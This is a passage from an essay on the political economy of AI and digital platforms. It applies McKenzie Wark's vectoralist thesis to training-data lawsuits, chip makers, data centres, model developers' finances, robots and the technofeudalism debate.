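Wark argues that this new ruling class lives less by taking surplus labour than by exploiting an information asymmetry, where one side of an exchange knows much more than the other. Economists' standard example is a used-car dealer who knows which cars are bad. In Wark's version, the asymmetry depends on collecting information from many people. For example, a map company uses the position and speed of a great many phones on the road to work out a driver's quickest route to the airport. The driver receives only the route, and although she has a fair idea of what information she gave the company, she can't see what everyone else gave.

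The owner earns income from the asymmetry by acting on it. A merchant who sells phone cases on Amazon can see her own sales, while Amazon can see every merchant's sales on the site. Rikap and Lundvall note that Amazon has used such knowledge to decide which successful product lines to enter. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using its sellers' private data to compete with them, so determined regulators can narrow the asymmetry.

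Users can also leave, though they seldom leave all at once. Guillier hopes for platforms that their users own, such as Resonate, a music-streaming cooperative that belongs to its artists and workers. Its developers chose not to write a recommendation algorithm, so listeners find music through each other. Guillier concedes that new platforms are hard to establish because one winner tends to take the whole market. A cooperative can treat its musicians better from its first day, but it starts with hardly any of the listeners they need.

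### Behavioural data and metadata

Much of what platforms collect is metadata, data about a communication or an action, such as when and where somebody made a call or how long they paused over a photograph. Francisco Nunes (2024), in *The Hacker Class Is Dead, Long Live the Hackers!*, argues that this has changed what the vectoralists take. The patents and copyrights they took came from the work of a recognisable group of people, whereas practically everyone produces metadata, usually without meaning to and often while not working.

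Nunes adds that the data are often useless without the vector that exploits them. Workers who took over their factory could go on making shoes, but a woman who got back the full record of her phone's movements would have a list of places she already knew she had been. He concludes that the hacker class can't win its freedom by reclaiming what it has produced, because most of it would be worthless to its members.

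An individual user has little bargaining power with a platform. If a platform earned $30 billion a year from the data of a billion people, the average user's data would bring in $30. But if one person left, the platform's predictions would be just as good, and it would lose only the few dollars it earned by advertising to her. Users together supply all the data the predictions are made from, but to bargain over the $30 billion they would have to act together, as strikers do, and they have no common workplace in which to organise.

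Nunes overstates the case a little. Data brokers buy and sell location and shopping records, so some of this data has value outside the company that collected it. Companies also sometimes lose control of the data they collect. In the 2010s the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality-quiz app, though people still dispute whether the data helped it much.

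Rikap and Lundvall emphasize a company's ability to use data more than the data themselves. Better predictions attract more users, who supply more data, which improve the predictions again. A competitor that bought one large batch of records would fall behind within months unless it could also process them and replace them with fresh ones. This requires data centres and cables, so data companies, unlike most brand owners, spend heavily on physical infrastructure.

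A company that relies on another company's vector for data can lose its supply. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and many people refused. Meta, Facebook's owner, estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 sales by about $10 billion. Apple could do this because it owned the iPhone's operating system, which Facebook's data had to come through.

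### Selling answers

A company that trains a language model combines several of these methods. It collects a large amount of text, much of it written by people who never dealt with the company, and adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts that text well. It then keeps the parameters on its own computers and charges customers for answers, usually by the token, a fragment of a word. Because customers never receive a copy of the model, the company can prevent copying by controlling access to it, without having to rely on copyright.

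Wark describes an earlier version of the collecting stage. Japanese manufacturers such as Toyota and Sony found that the people doing a job knew most about how to do it well, and they learned to draw information as well as labour from their workers. Unlike those workers, most of the people whose writing was used to train language models were not employed by the companies that collected it, and many found out afterwards that their writing had been used.

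Wark's asymmetry also applies to AI models. A person who asks a model to fix a spreadsheet gets one repaired spreadsheet, while the company can see which requests its model handles badly across millions of users. Many providers promise business customers not to train on their data, which suggests those customers know their data has value.

Locking up the parameters gives a company only limited protection from competition. A competitor can buy many of the model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The company's terms of service may forbid this, but it can be hard to detect. Customers can also leave a model more easily than a social network, since their friends needn't move with them and a programmer can often switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also push prices down. The $1.20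 in the example above could therefore come about without theft.

### Who gets paid for training data

People whose work was used to train a model can charge for that use only if the law lets them refuse it. In the United States, this depends mostly on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the work's market.

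In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training AI with books. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), both decisions depended on the facts of each case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training and the company's central library of pirated books separately, and ruled that only the training was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the plaintiffs had produced little evidence of harm to their sales, and he warned that other authors might do better.

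Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026. The payment was compensation for piracy, so it doesn't set a price for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that bought and scanned the books would have owed only their purchase price.

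The first American appeal ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of them to train a search engine for lawyers. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* sets out Thomson Reuters' complaint that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the material through another company, LegalEase. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was unfair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

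Lawyers disagree about how far this decision reaches. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging, which is much broader than the judge's own summary. Kevin Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that companies training generative models have reason to be nervous. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access, calls the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, and Ross's search engine only found existing court opinions. Williams still described the question as unsettled on 5 November 2026, in *Where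 US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, explains that the trial judge gave a lot of weight to the damage Ross did to a market for legal training data. But such a market exists mainly if the law makes people buy licences, so a court that counts lost licence fees as harm is already partly assuming that the owner was entitled to them.

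Some AI companies have paid for information without waiting for the courts. According to press reports, Google's 2024 agreement with the discussion site Reddit is worth about $60 million a year, and Amazon's 2025 agreement with the *New York Times* is worth $20 million to $25 million a year. Reddit's users wrote the posts, but Reddit collects the money. Thomson Reuters' headnotes likewise belong to the company, not to the editors who wrote them. Novelists who kept their copyrights do receive money from the Anthropic settlement, but most of the other payments go from one owner of information to another. The people who produced the information, whom Wark calls hackers, benefit only if the owners pass some of the money on.

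Having to pay for training data can also protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, five years before it lost its appeal. Licence fees could drive out smaller companies without a lawsuit. If every developer had to pay a flat $500 million for training data, the company with a billion units in the earlier example would need another 50 cents a unit to cover the fee, and the one with 200 million units would need another $2.50. A royalty set as a percentage of sales would take the same share of each company's revenue, so writers who want payment without further entrenching the largest AI companies have a reason to ask for that instead.

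## Who owns the chips, data centres, models and robots

The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors is much less than it spends on compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI. It spent $5.6 billion on compute between April and June 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Most of that money goes to data centre owners. They pay chip designers, who pay the factories that make the chips.

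When a chatbot drafts a letter, several owners may each receive part of what the user pays. The harder an owner is to replace, the more it can charge. Replacing a supplier gets easier when companies enter its market and harder when they leave, so the owners who do best in 2026 may not do best in 2030.

### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that run AI. It reported sales of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. For every $100 of sales, Nvidia spent about $25 on the goods and another $8 on research, marketing and administration. That left an operating profit of $67, compared with $10 at a carmaker that is doing well.

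Part of the explanation is software. Programmers have written AI code with Nvidia's tools, known as CUDA, since 2007, and a customer who switches to another make of chip has to adapt and retest that code. Nvidia can also reserve scarce factory space and memory chips far in advance, so a start-up with a better design would still have to wait for somebody to make it. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

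Nvidia is vulnerable because it relies on a few very large customers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, the top four or five accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Buyers of that size can afford to design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* ranks Google as the largest owner, with around 25 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's stock is its own chips, called TPUs. Nvidia also assumes no data-centre chip sales to China in its next forecast, which leaves that market to Chinese designers such as Huawei.

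Nvidia looks more like Wark's vectoralist than any other company in this chain. It owns designs and software, and contractors own the factories. But the main contractor, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), is much harder to replace than a shoe factory. It spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, and its most advanced production lines need machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Samsung and Intel have spent heavily for years without catching up.

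One test of Wark's thesis, described in an earlier section, is whether the owner of a design or the owner of a scarce factory gives way when they disagree over price. TSMC, the factory owner here, has done well. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods, rose from about 54 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. In 2024 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed publicly that TSMC was charging too little. Nvidia's margin is higher still, so it could absorb a higher price. Even so, a heavy industrial plant can earn a rent when hardly anyone else can build one and the owner of the design can't easily take the work elsewhere.

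### Data centres and the cloud

The biggest buyers of AI chips are the "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate covers chips from five manufacturers, so it probably misses some smaller owners.

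Their capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment, has few precedents. The table uses company figures from the autumn results, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | July to September 2026, $ billion | Plan for 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 |
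| Google | 51.4 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135 to 145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720 to 740 |

The Amazon figure includes warehouses and other equipment for its shops. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion. Even so, the four companies spent 84 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

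Few companies can pay for this out of their own income, and even these four are finding it harder. Fitzgerald calculates that their free cash flow, the cash their operations generate minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have yet to begin.

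Much of the equipment will not last long. Google told investors that servers and networking gear made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally have useful lives of six years. If nearly all of the $51.4 billion it spent in one quarter went on technical infrastructure, this equipment cost about $33 billion and will add roughly $5.5 billion a year to depreciation over its useful life. Ricardo thought machines rarely earn a lasting rent because better ones keep arriving, and AI chips improve unusually fast. A data centre's building, land and power connection hold their value much longer.

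Access to electricity is also a barrier to entry. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes, and a utility may need years to connect a site of that size. Companies that secured sites early therefore have an advantage that late entrants can't buy quickly.

The cloud business is profitable for now. Amazon Web Services kept about 35 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in 2025. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48 per cent in the latest quarter, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Ricardo's silk makers earned extra profit under the same conditions, until more silk reached the market. Every large cloud company is adding capacity at the same time, so the price of renting a chip may also fall.

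New owners have appeared. Nvidia reports data-centre sales of $60.1 billion to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies. Sales to everyone else nearly tripled in a year, and the growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from roughly 69 per cent to 56 per cent. This doesn't show whether the hyperscalers' control of compute is weakening, because they also install chips of their own design, which Nvidia's accounts don't include. Elon Musk's company xAI, which started in 2023, shows how fast a rich newcomer can become an owner. It is now part of SpaceX, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) records that SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

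A data centre may be an intensive vector in Wark's terms, but it is also heavy industrial plant. Her vectoralists leave the plant to others, whereas cloud companies are buying land, transformers and cooling equipment at a rate that few manufacturers have matched. Meta does share the ownership of some of its data centres. It owns 20 per cent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and has agreed to lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors own the other 80 per cent, much as property investors own the buildings of a hotel chain that keeps only the brand. But Meta must commit to paying the rent, and its own capital expenditure is still rising.

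### Companies that make the models

The companies with the leading AI models differ in how much hardware they own. Epoch AI measures the compute they use in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Its middle estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceX's. The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while the other three belong to groups with their own fleets of chips.

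Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, is the best-documented case. In the first half of 2026 it had capital expenditure of $482 million and revenue of $16.3 billion. On those figures it looks like a typical vectoralist company, because it owns the valuable model parameters but runs them on other companies' machines. It made an operating profit of 10 per cent of revenue on one measure, but that measure leaves out what Anthropic paid its staff in shares, which is a real cost to the existing owners.

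The owners of the machines take more. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue from April to June on compute, or $48 of every $100 that customers paid. Suppose the data centre's owner spends $24 of that on chips and $12 on buildings, power and staff, and keeps $12. If Nvidia supplied the chips at the margin described above, about $16 of the $24 would be its operating profit. In this example, Nvidia earns more from the $100 than either the cloud company or Anthropic. A cloud company that designs its own chips keeps Nvidia's $16, less the cost of designing them, which gives Google and Amazon a good reason to do so.

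Renting also brings obligations. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, 70 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel. The total depends on what one includes. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a higher one of roughly $800 billion. All three totals are many times the company's yearly revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time.

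That puts Anthropic closer to Wark's stitching company than to her brand owner. Perhaps for that reason, it has begun to move towards owning physical infrastructure. In some cases, instead of leasing fully equipped data centres, it will buy the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80 per cent of a centre's cost, and install them in buildings that others operate. Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres.

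In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (2026), the communications scholar Scott Timcke describes the same arrangement in Marxist terms. He treats a trained model as fixed capital, like a machine used in many rounds of production, except that serving another user costs almost nothing. Because the industry needs huge investment in chips and power but little labour, he expects it to have trouble earning the money back. The accounts support him on the scale of the investment but fit less well with his claim about the cost of serving users. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running models for customers, so answering questions is also expensive.

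Timcke's doubts about revenue also look weaker now than when many AI companies had little to sell. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to press reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, adds that growth slowed in the third quarter and the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend.

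### What it costs to catch up

Anyone who wants to compete with these companies needs a model nearly as good as theirs. Timcke collects estimates that put the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at several million dollars and that of GPT-4 (2023) at $50 million to $100 million, along with industry forecasts of up to $1 billion for later models. If costs had kept multiplying, only a handful of companies could have continued to compete.

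Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and works, have contributed more to recent gains than extra compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

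A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million in computing. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second but typically manages perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, so the run would take around 70 million chip-hours, at $2 each. A great many companies could easily afford that, but a university department could not. The fleet that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic could finish the run in two or three days.

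If algorithms matter most, a leader's advantage is also easier to lose. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and laboratories publish some of their methods. A competitor can train its own model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. An entrant that copies a method avoids paying for the failed attempts that led to it.

However, laboratories find the methods by running large numbers of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments and a smaller part for final training runs. The $140 million therefore covers only the last step. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His statement makes it more likely that followers can stay close behind, but leaves it doubtful that they could take the lead cheaply.

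Evidence since early 2026 fits that reading. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloud companies compete to host open models at low prices, and Chinese companies make the strongest open models.

American businesses are using Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the practice that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the work. The chairs consider this a security risk. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead. If Congress also restricted private use, the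 sellers of closed American models would lose some of their cheapest competition, as English landlords did when the Corn Laws restricted grain imports.

Prices have fallen even without new entrants. According to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents two years later. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also undercut each other. All three sell models close to the best available, and each has held the lead at some point, so a customer who finds one too expensive can buy from another.

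The price of a given AI ability can fall sharply while total spending rises, because customers keep moving to newer models and giving them longer tasks. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, although open models were only about four months behind. Businesses evidently pay a lot for that lead, because a model that finishes a job correctly at the first attempt saves a programmer far more than the difference in price. Such a lead earns money only while the company keeps renewing it, so the income is closer to Schumpeter's temporary profit than to a landlord's rent.

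Getting into the AI race has also cost less than the headlines suggest. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so after counting its income, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach the front. A newcomer in late 2026 would have to spend more, because it would be competing for the same chips and the same few researchers against companies with reserves on that scale.

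### Applications and bundling

An application is the part that the user sees, such as a writing assistant or a program that answers customer complaints. It is the cheapest layer to enter, since a small team can rent a model by the token and start selling within weeks. Competitors can do the same, and the team's model supplier may also sell a rival product. Cursor, for example, buys access to Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Open-weight models let such companies depend less on these suppliers, which may be one reason why the House chairs found Cursor's maker using one.

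Companies with a large existing audience can more easily fund AI products that lose money. Google Search brought in $63.4 billion between July and September 2026. Its growth slowed to 12 per cent, from 19 per cent at the start of the year, and some investors fear that AI will reduce its revenue. Meta's agent, Muse, carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta says that Muse takes a great deal of computing to run and will need to become more than ten times as efficient in the next year before it can cover its costs. Meta can use its advertising income to fund Muse until then, whereas a start-up with the same product and losses would need patient investors.

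Established companies can also bundle new products with old ones. Microsoft included its meeting program Teams in the Office package that most large firms already bought, and in 2020 its rival Slack complained to the European Commission that customers had no reason to pay for an alternative. The Commission took until 2025 to secure a commitment from Microsoft to offer Office without Teams at a lower price. An AI assistant inside Word has the same advantage and can also access the user's documents.

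Bundling also happens up and down the chain. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues' *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026) argues that the big cloud companies have replaced the arm's-length contracts once usual in the technology industry with partnerships, investments and outright purchases at every layer. The best-known example is Microsoft's link with OpenAI, which is also its competitor. The paper also argues that such ties create an impression of competition that conceals how closely the companies depend on each other. That seems right about who finances whom, but the companies do compete closely on price and performance, since customers have switched suppliers and paid less.

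Chip designers also have good reason to want models to be free. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download most open-weight models, for $12.9 billion, The Information reported. If nobody can charge much for models, customers have more to spend on chips, just as cheap cars increase demand for oil. Open models that weaken Anthropic's and OpenAI's hold on their customers may therefore strengthen Nvidia's. Free models could leave the AI industry just as concentrated, with the profit going to chip companies instead of model developers.

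An application can be a vector in its own right, because it controls what reaches the user and records what the user does with it. Running one does not require heavy infrastructure. A small company with a popular application would fit Wark's theory perfectly, but most applications with a billion or more users belong to the companies in the capital spending table.

### Robots

The robot industry is much smaller, and China is the most important country in it. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, most of them mechanical arms for jobs such as welding and moving parts. China installed 295,000 of them, or 54 per cent. Chinese manufacturers sold 57 per cent of the robots in their home market, the first time they had outsold foreign companies there. The Chinese appliance company Midea also owns Kuka, one of Germany's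 best-known robot makers.

Making robots is profitable by engineering standards but only modestly so by those of AI. The Japanese company Fanuc made an operating profit of about 20 per cent of sales in the year to March 2025. The robotics division of the Swiss-Swedish group ABB made about 12 per cent in 2024. In 2025 ABB agreed to sell the division to the Japanese investor SoftBank for $5.4 billion. Amazon spends that much on capital equipment in about a week, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

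Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs, get a lot of attention but sell in small numbers. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, most of them from two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree. Unitree introduced a small model that year at $5,900, so entering the market can't be very expensive, though a cheap robot that can walk and dance is much less capable than one that can do a day's work in a warehouse. Outside China, SoftBank was considering buying a majority stake in the humanoid maker 1X in August 2026, according to The Information.

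The buyer of a robot owns it like any other machine and can keep using it whatever happens to the seller. The maker may gain control if robots come to depend on software that it updates remotely. Language models were trained on text that already existed, but there is no comparable store of recordings of hands folding laundry or wiring a fuse box. A maker with 100,000 robots at work could collect such recordings every day, improve the software for all of them, and pull ahead of a maker with 1,000. If this happens, the maker would have something close to Wark's vector, even though its customers would own the robots. So far, too few robots are in use to show whether learning from use will be as powerful in robotics as it was in web search.

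Robot motors also need magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 the Chinese government began to require export licences for several of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule was affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla owned the robot's design and software but depended on Chinese export licences for the magnets.

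## The dispute over whether this is a new class or still capitalism

Nvidia fits Wark's description of a vectoralist company quite well, while Amazon, with its warehouses and data centres, fits it only in part. Both companies also act as Marx thought capitalists do, in that they hire people, sell things for more than they cost, and reinvest much of the profit. Most of Wark's Marxist critics accept a good deal of her account of how such companies make money, but they doubt that explaining it requires a new ruling class or a new economic system.

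### Wages, property and markets

*Capital Is Not Dead*, Mark Steven's 2020 review in the *Sydney Review of Books*, raises the simplest objection. Steven loosely defines capitalism as widespread dependence on wages, property that its owners can sell, and production for profit in a market. By that definition the world is obviously still capitalist. Wark concedes, in a passage he quotes, that there is "plenty of evidence for this still being capitalism or mostly capitalism", but asks whether an additional mode of production is emerging. In that case, Steven asks, why not just call it capital?

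Wark can answer that such a definition shows whether capitalism exists, but not whether capitalists are the dominant class. In England in 1820, landlords still owned most of the land and tenants still paid them rent. Anyone who checked only for those features would have concluded that the old landed order was intact, although cotton and coal were already making other people rich. Steven's conditions would likewise still hold if vectoralists dictated terms to every factory owner in the world.

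This reply defends the thesis against Steven's definition, but it provides no evidence that vectoralists do dictate terms to factory owners. Steven suspects that the book is mainly meant to jolt its readers. Other writers keep the word "capitalism" and qualify it, as in platform capitalism or surveillance capitalism, while Wark declares capitalism dead so that people will look at it afresh.

*How Wearisome Eternity* (Drumm, 2019), a sympathetic review, explains why Wark thought a jolt was necessary. It argues that many Marxists define the present by the communism that has not arrived, so they count anything short of communism as capitalism. People who reason this way could never notice one exploitative system replacing another. Drumm admits that Wark's book leaves out the economics and geopolitics of the 1970s, when Wark thinks the vectoralists rose, but says this doesn't matter in a thought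 experiment. The omission still matters for judging whether the thought experiment describes the world.

### Naming an epoch while it lasts

In *Capital is Dead. Long Live Capital!*, Maïa Pal and Neal Harris object to Wark's use of the concept "mode of production", which they argue is useful for classifying whole historical periods in retrospect. They rely on the historian Jairus Banaji, who separates two meanings of the term in Marx. It can mean a way of working, or an epoch with its own laws of motion. The main law of capitalism is that competition forces every firm to cut its costs and reinvest. New ways of working appear all the time within a single epoch. Showing that the epoch itself has changed requires identifying the new laws, which is possible only once the change is complete.

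By that standard, Wark has described new ways of working. Some people now make something different every day, and companies coordinate their suppliers through data. But Pal and Harris think owners still get their surplus by controlling labour. They also think it is incoherent to say that capitalism overlaps with other modes of production, because competition drives it to absorb whatever surrounds it.

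Pal and Harris's rule would also count against Marx. He published *Capital* in 1867, when most of the world's people farmed and slavery was still legal in Brazil and Cuba, so the change he described was hardly complete. Pal and Harris could reply that the laws of capitalism were already visible in England. If so, it is fair to ask Wark to name something that competition forces vector owners, but not manufacturers, to do. She comes closest when she describes vector owners' drive to turn everything into data, but a manufacturer trying to cut costs would want the data too.

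Pal and Harris also complain that Wark says little about how ruling groups deal with one another, especially governments. Their example is the undersea cables that carry nearly all data between continents, a clear example of a vector. American companies own many of them, but governments have a say in where they come ashore and on what conditions. Bude, a small town in Cornwall near where a telegraph cable landed in the nineteenth century, was due to have nine cables by 2024, and Marseille sixteen by 2025. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, has a station near Bude, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the agency was tapping cables and sharing what it found with its American counterpart.

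Pal and Harris compare these arrangements with the extraterritorial rights of the great powers in the nineteenth century. A British merchant accused of a crime in Shanghai went before a British court, so Britain had power over trade there without the expense of governing China. Pal and Harris think technology companies and governments now manage cables and data similarly, and they treat this as an old imperial strategy, though they say they can't fully settle the question. The comparison counts against the strongest version of Wark's thesis, because a class that needs permits for its cables, and whose cables spies can tap, doesn't rule alone. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of the class, since English manufacturers were a class even though they relied on the Royal Navy.

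### Rent or profit

Several writers agree with Wark that capitalism is giving way, but they call its successor technofeudalism. They claim that platform owners living on rent have displaced capitalism's markets and profits. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review essay, credits Wark with the provocation behind the idea. The economist Cédric Durand published the first book on technofeudalism in French in 2020, and Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, followed with a more popular one in 2023. Durand's main disagreement is with Wark's view that information will become the main source of value. He argues that Silicon Valley relies on other places to assemble its goods, grow its food and take its waste.

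Durand (2022), in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, takes his idea of feudalism from the medievalist Guy Bois, who described it as small-scale production by individuals plus a levy that lords collected through political force. Durand drops the small-scale production, since people depend on one another's work more than ever, but keeps the levy. He argues that using a search engine or selling through a platform is unlike buying a loaf of bread, because the user wants access to a system that works well only because so many others use it. He compares the platform's income to a road toll.

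The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks this description misses what the companies do. The owner of a waterfall can charge a mill to use it without doing any work, whereas Google and Amazon spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, summarises and replies to the latest version of Morozov's argument. Morozov points to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 (their plans for 2026 are more than twice as large) and to their price wars over AI services. He compares cloud computing to the industrial equipment that Siemens sells. In his view, competition makes these companies invest, as it does any capitalist.

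Morozov also uses the third volume of *Capital* to answer the objection that a company with hardly any workers can't be earning a capitalist profit. Suppose two firms each spend £100 in a year, and every pound of wages yields a pound of surplus. One spends £90 on machines and materials and £10 on wages, so its workers produce £10 of surplus. The other spends £50 on each, so its workers produce £50. If owners can move their money freely, they will leave the first firm's trade for the second's until both are equally profitable. Each firm then earns £30 of the £60 total surplus, a return of 30 per cent. The automated firm gets £20 of its £30 from the other firm's workers, and Marx still calls it profit.

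If nobody can enter the automated firm's trade, its owner might take £50 of the £60 and leave the other firm £10. The extra £20 is a rent, because it lasts only as long as competitors stay out. Morozov and Durand disagree mainly about which of these cases the technology industry resembles.

Durand concedes that a digital service can lose its position. Facebook displaced MySpace, which was the most visited American website in 2006. But he thinks scale has become an almost insurmountable barrier for smaller companies. He adds that heavy spending doesn't prove a company is competing as capitalists do, because feudal lords also tried to outspend each other on fortifications, wars and parties. He would rather look at the effects on everyone else. In the example, the second firm's profit rate has dropped from 30 per cent to 10, and it will probably invest less. Durand reports that net private investment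 (spending on buildings and equipment, minus wear) collapsed after 2008 in the United States, Britain and the euro area and had not recovered by 2024. Growth in output per hour has been slowing since the mid-1990s.

These figures fit Durand's argument but don't establish it. On his own chart, investment in the rich countries has trended downwards since the early 1970s, decades before Google existed, and he acknowledges that finance, inequality and government policy also affect it. His evidence on profits is ambiguous too. In the United States, profits at the 90th percentile were 2.1 times the median in the 1970s and more than six times the median by 2017, but the gap disappears when all the companies' assets are counted, including cash and intangibles such as patents. Durand suspects that the leading companies have been growing by buying others. But the pattern would look the same if they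 were earning an ordinary return on investments that the narrower measure leaves out.

His comparison with feudal lords fits some technology companies but not others. Feudal lords didn't make bread cheaper by building bigger castles, whereas the price of a given standard of AI has dropped enormously since 2022, as Morozov would expect. Apple's app store looks much more like a toll. Apple took 30 per cent of most app sales from 2008 and halved the rate for small developers only in 2021, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. Durand says the system will have changed when income from appropriation exceeds income from exploiting labour, but he doesn't insist that this has already happened and acknowledges that nobody yet has the statistics to measure it.

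### Cloud capital

In August 2026 Varoufakis answered his Marxist critics in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, published by ZNetwork. He concedes a lot, although his book is subtitled *What Killed Capitalism*. He denies that history is going backwards, accepts that capitalism has always included rents, and rejects the popular idea that personal data are the new land. He also agrees with Morozov that companies such as Google and Microsoft invest as ruthlessly as Ford once did.

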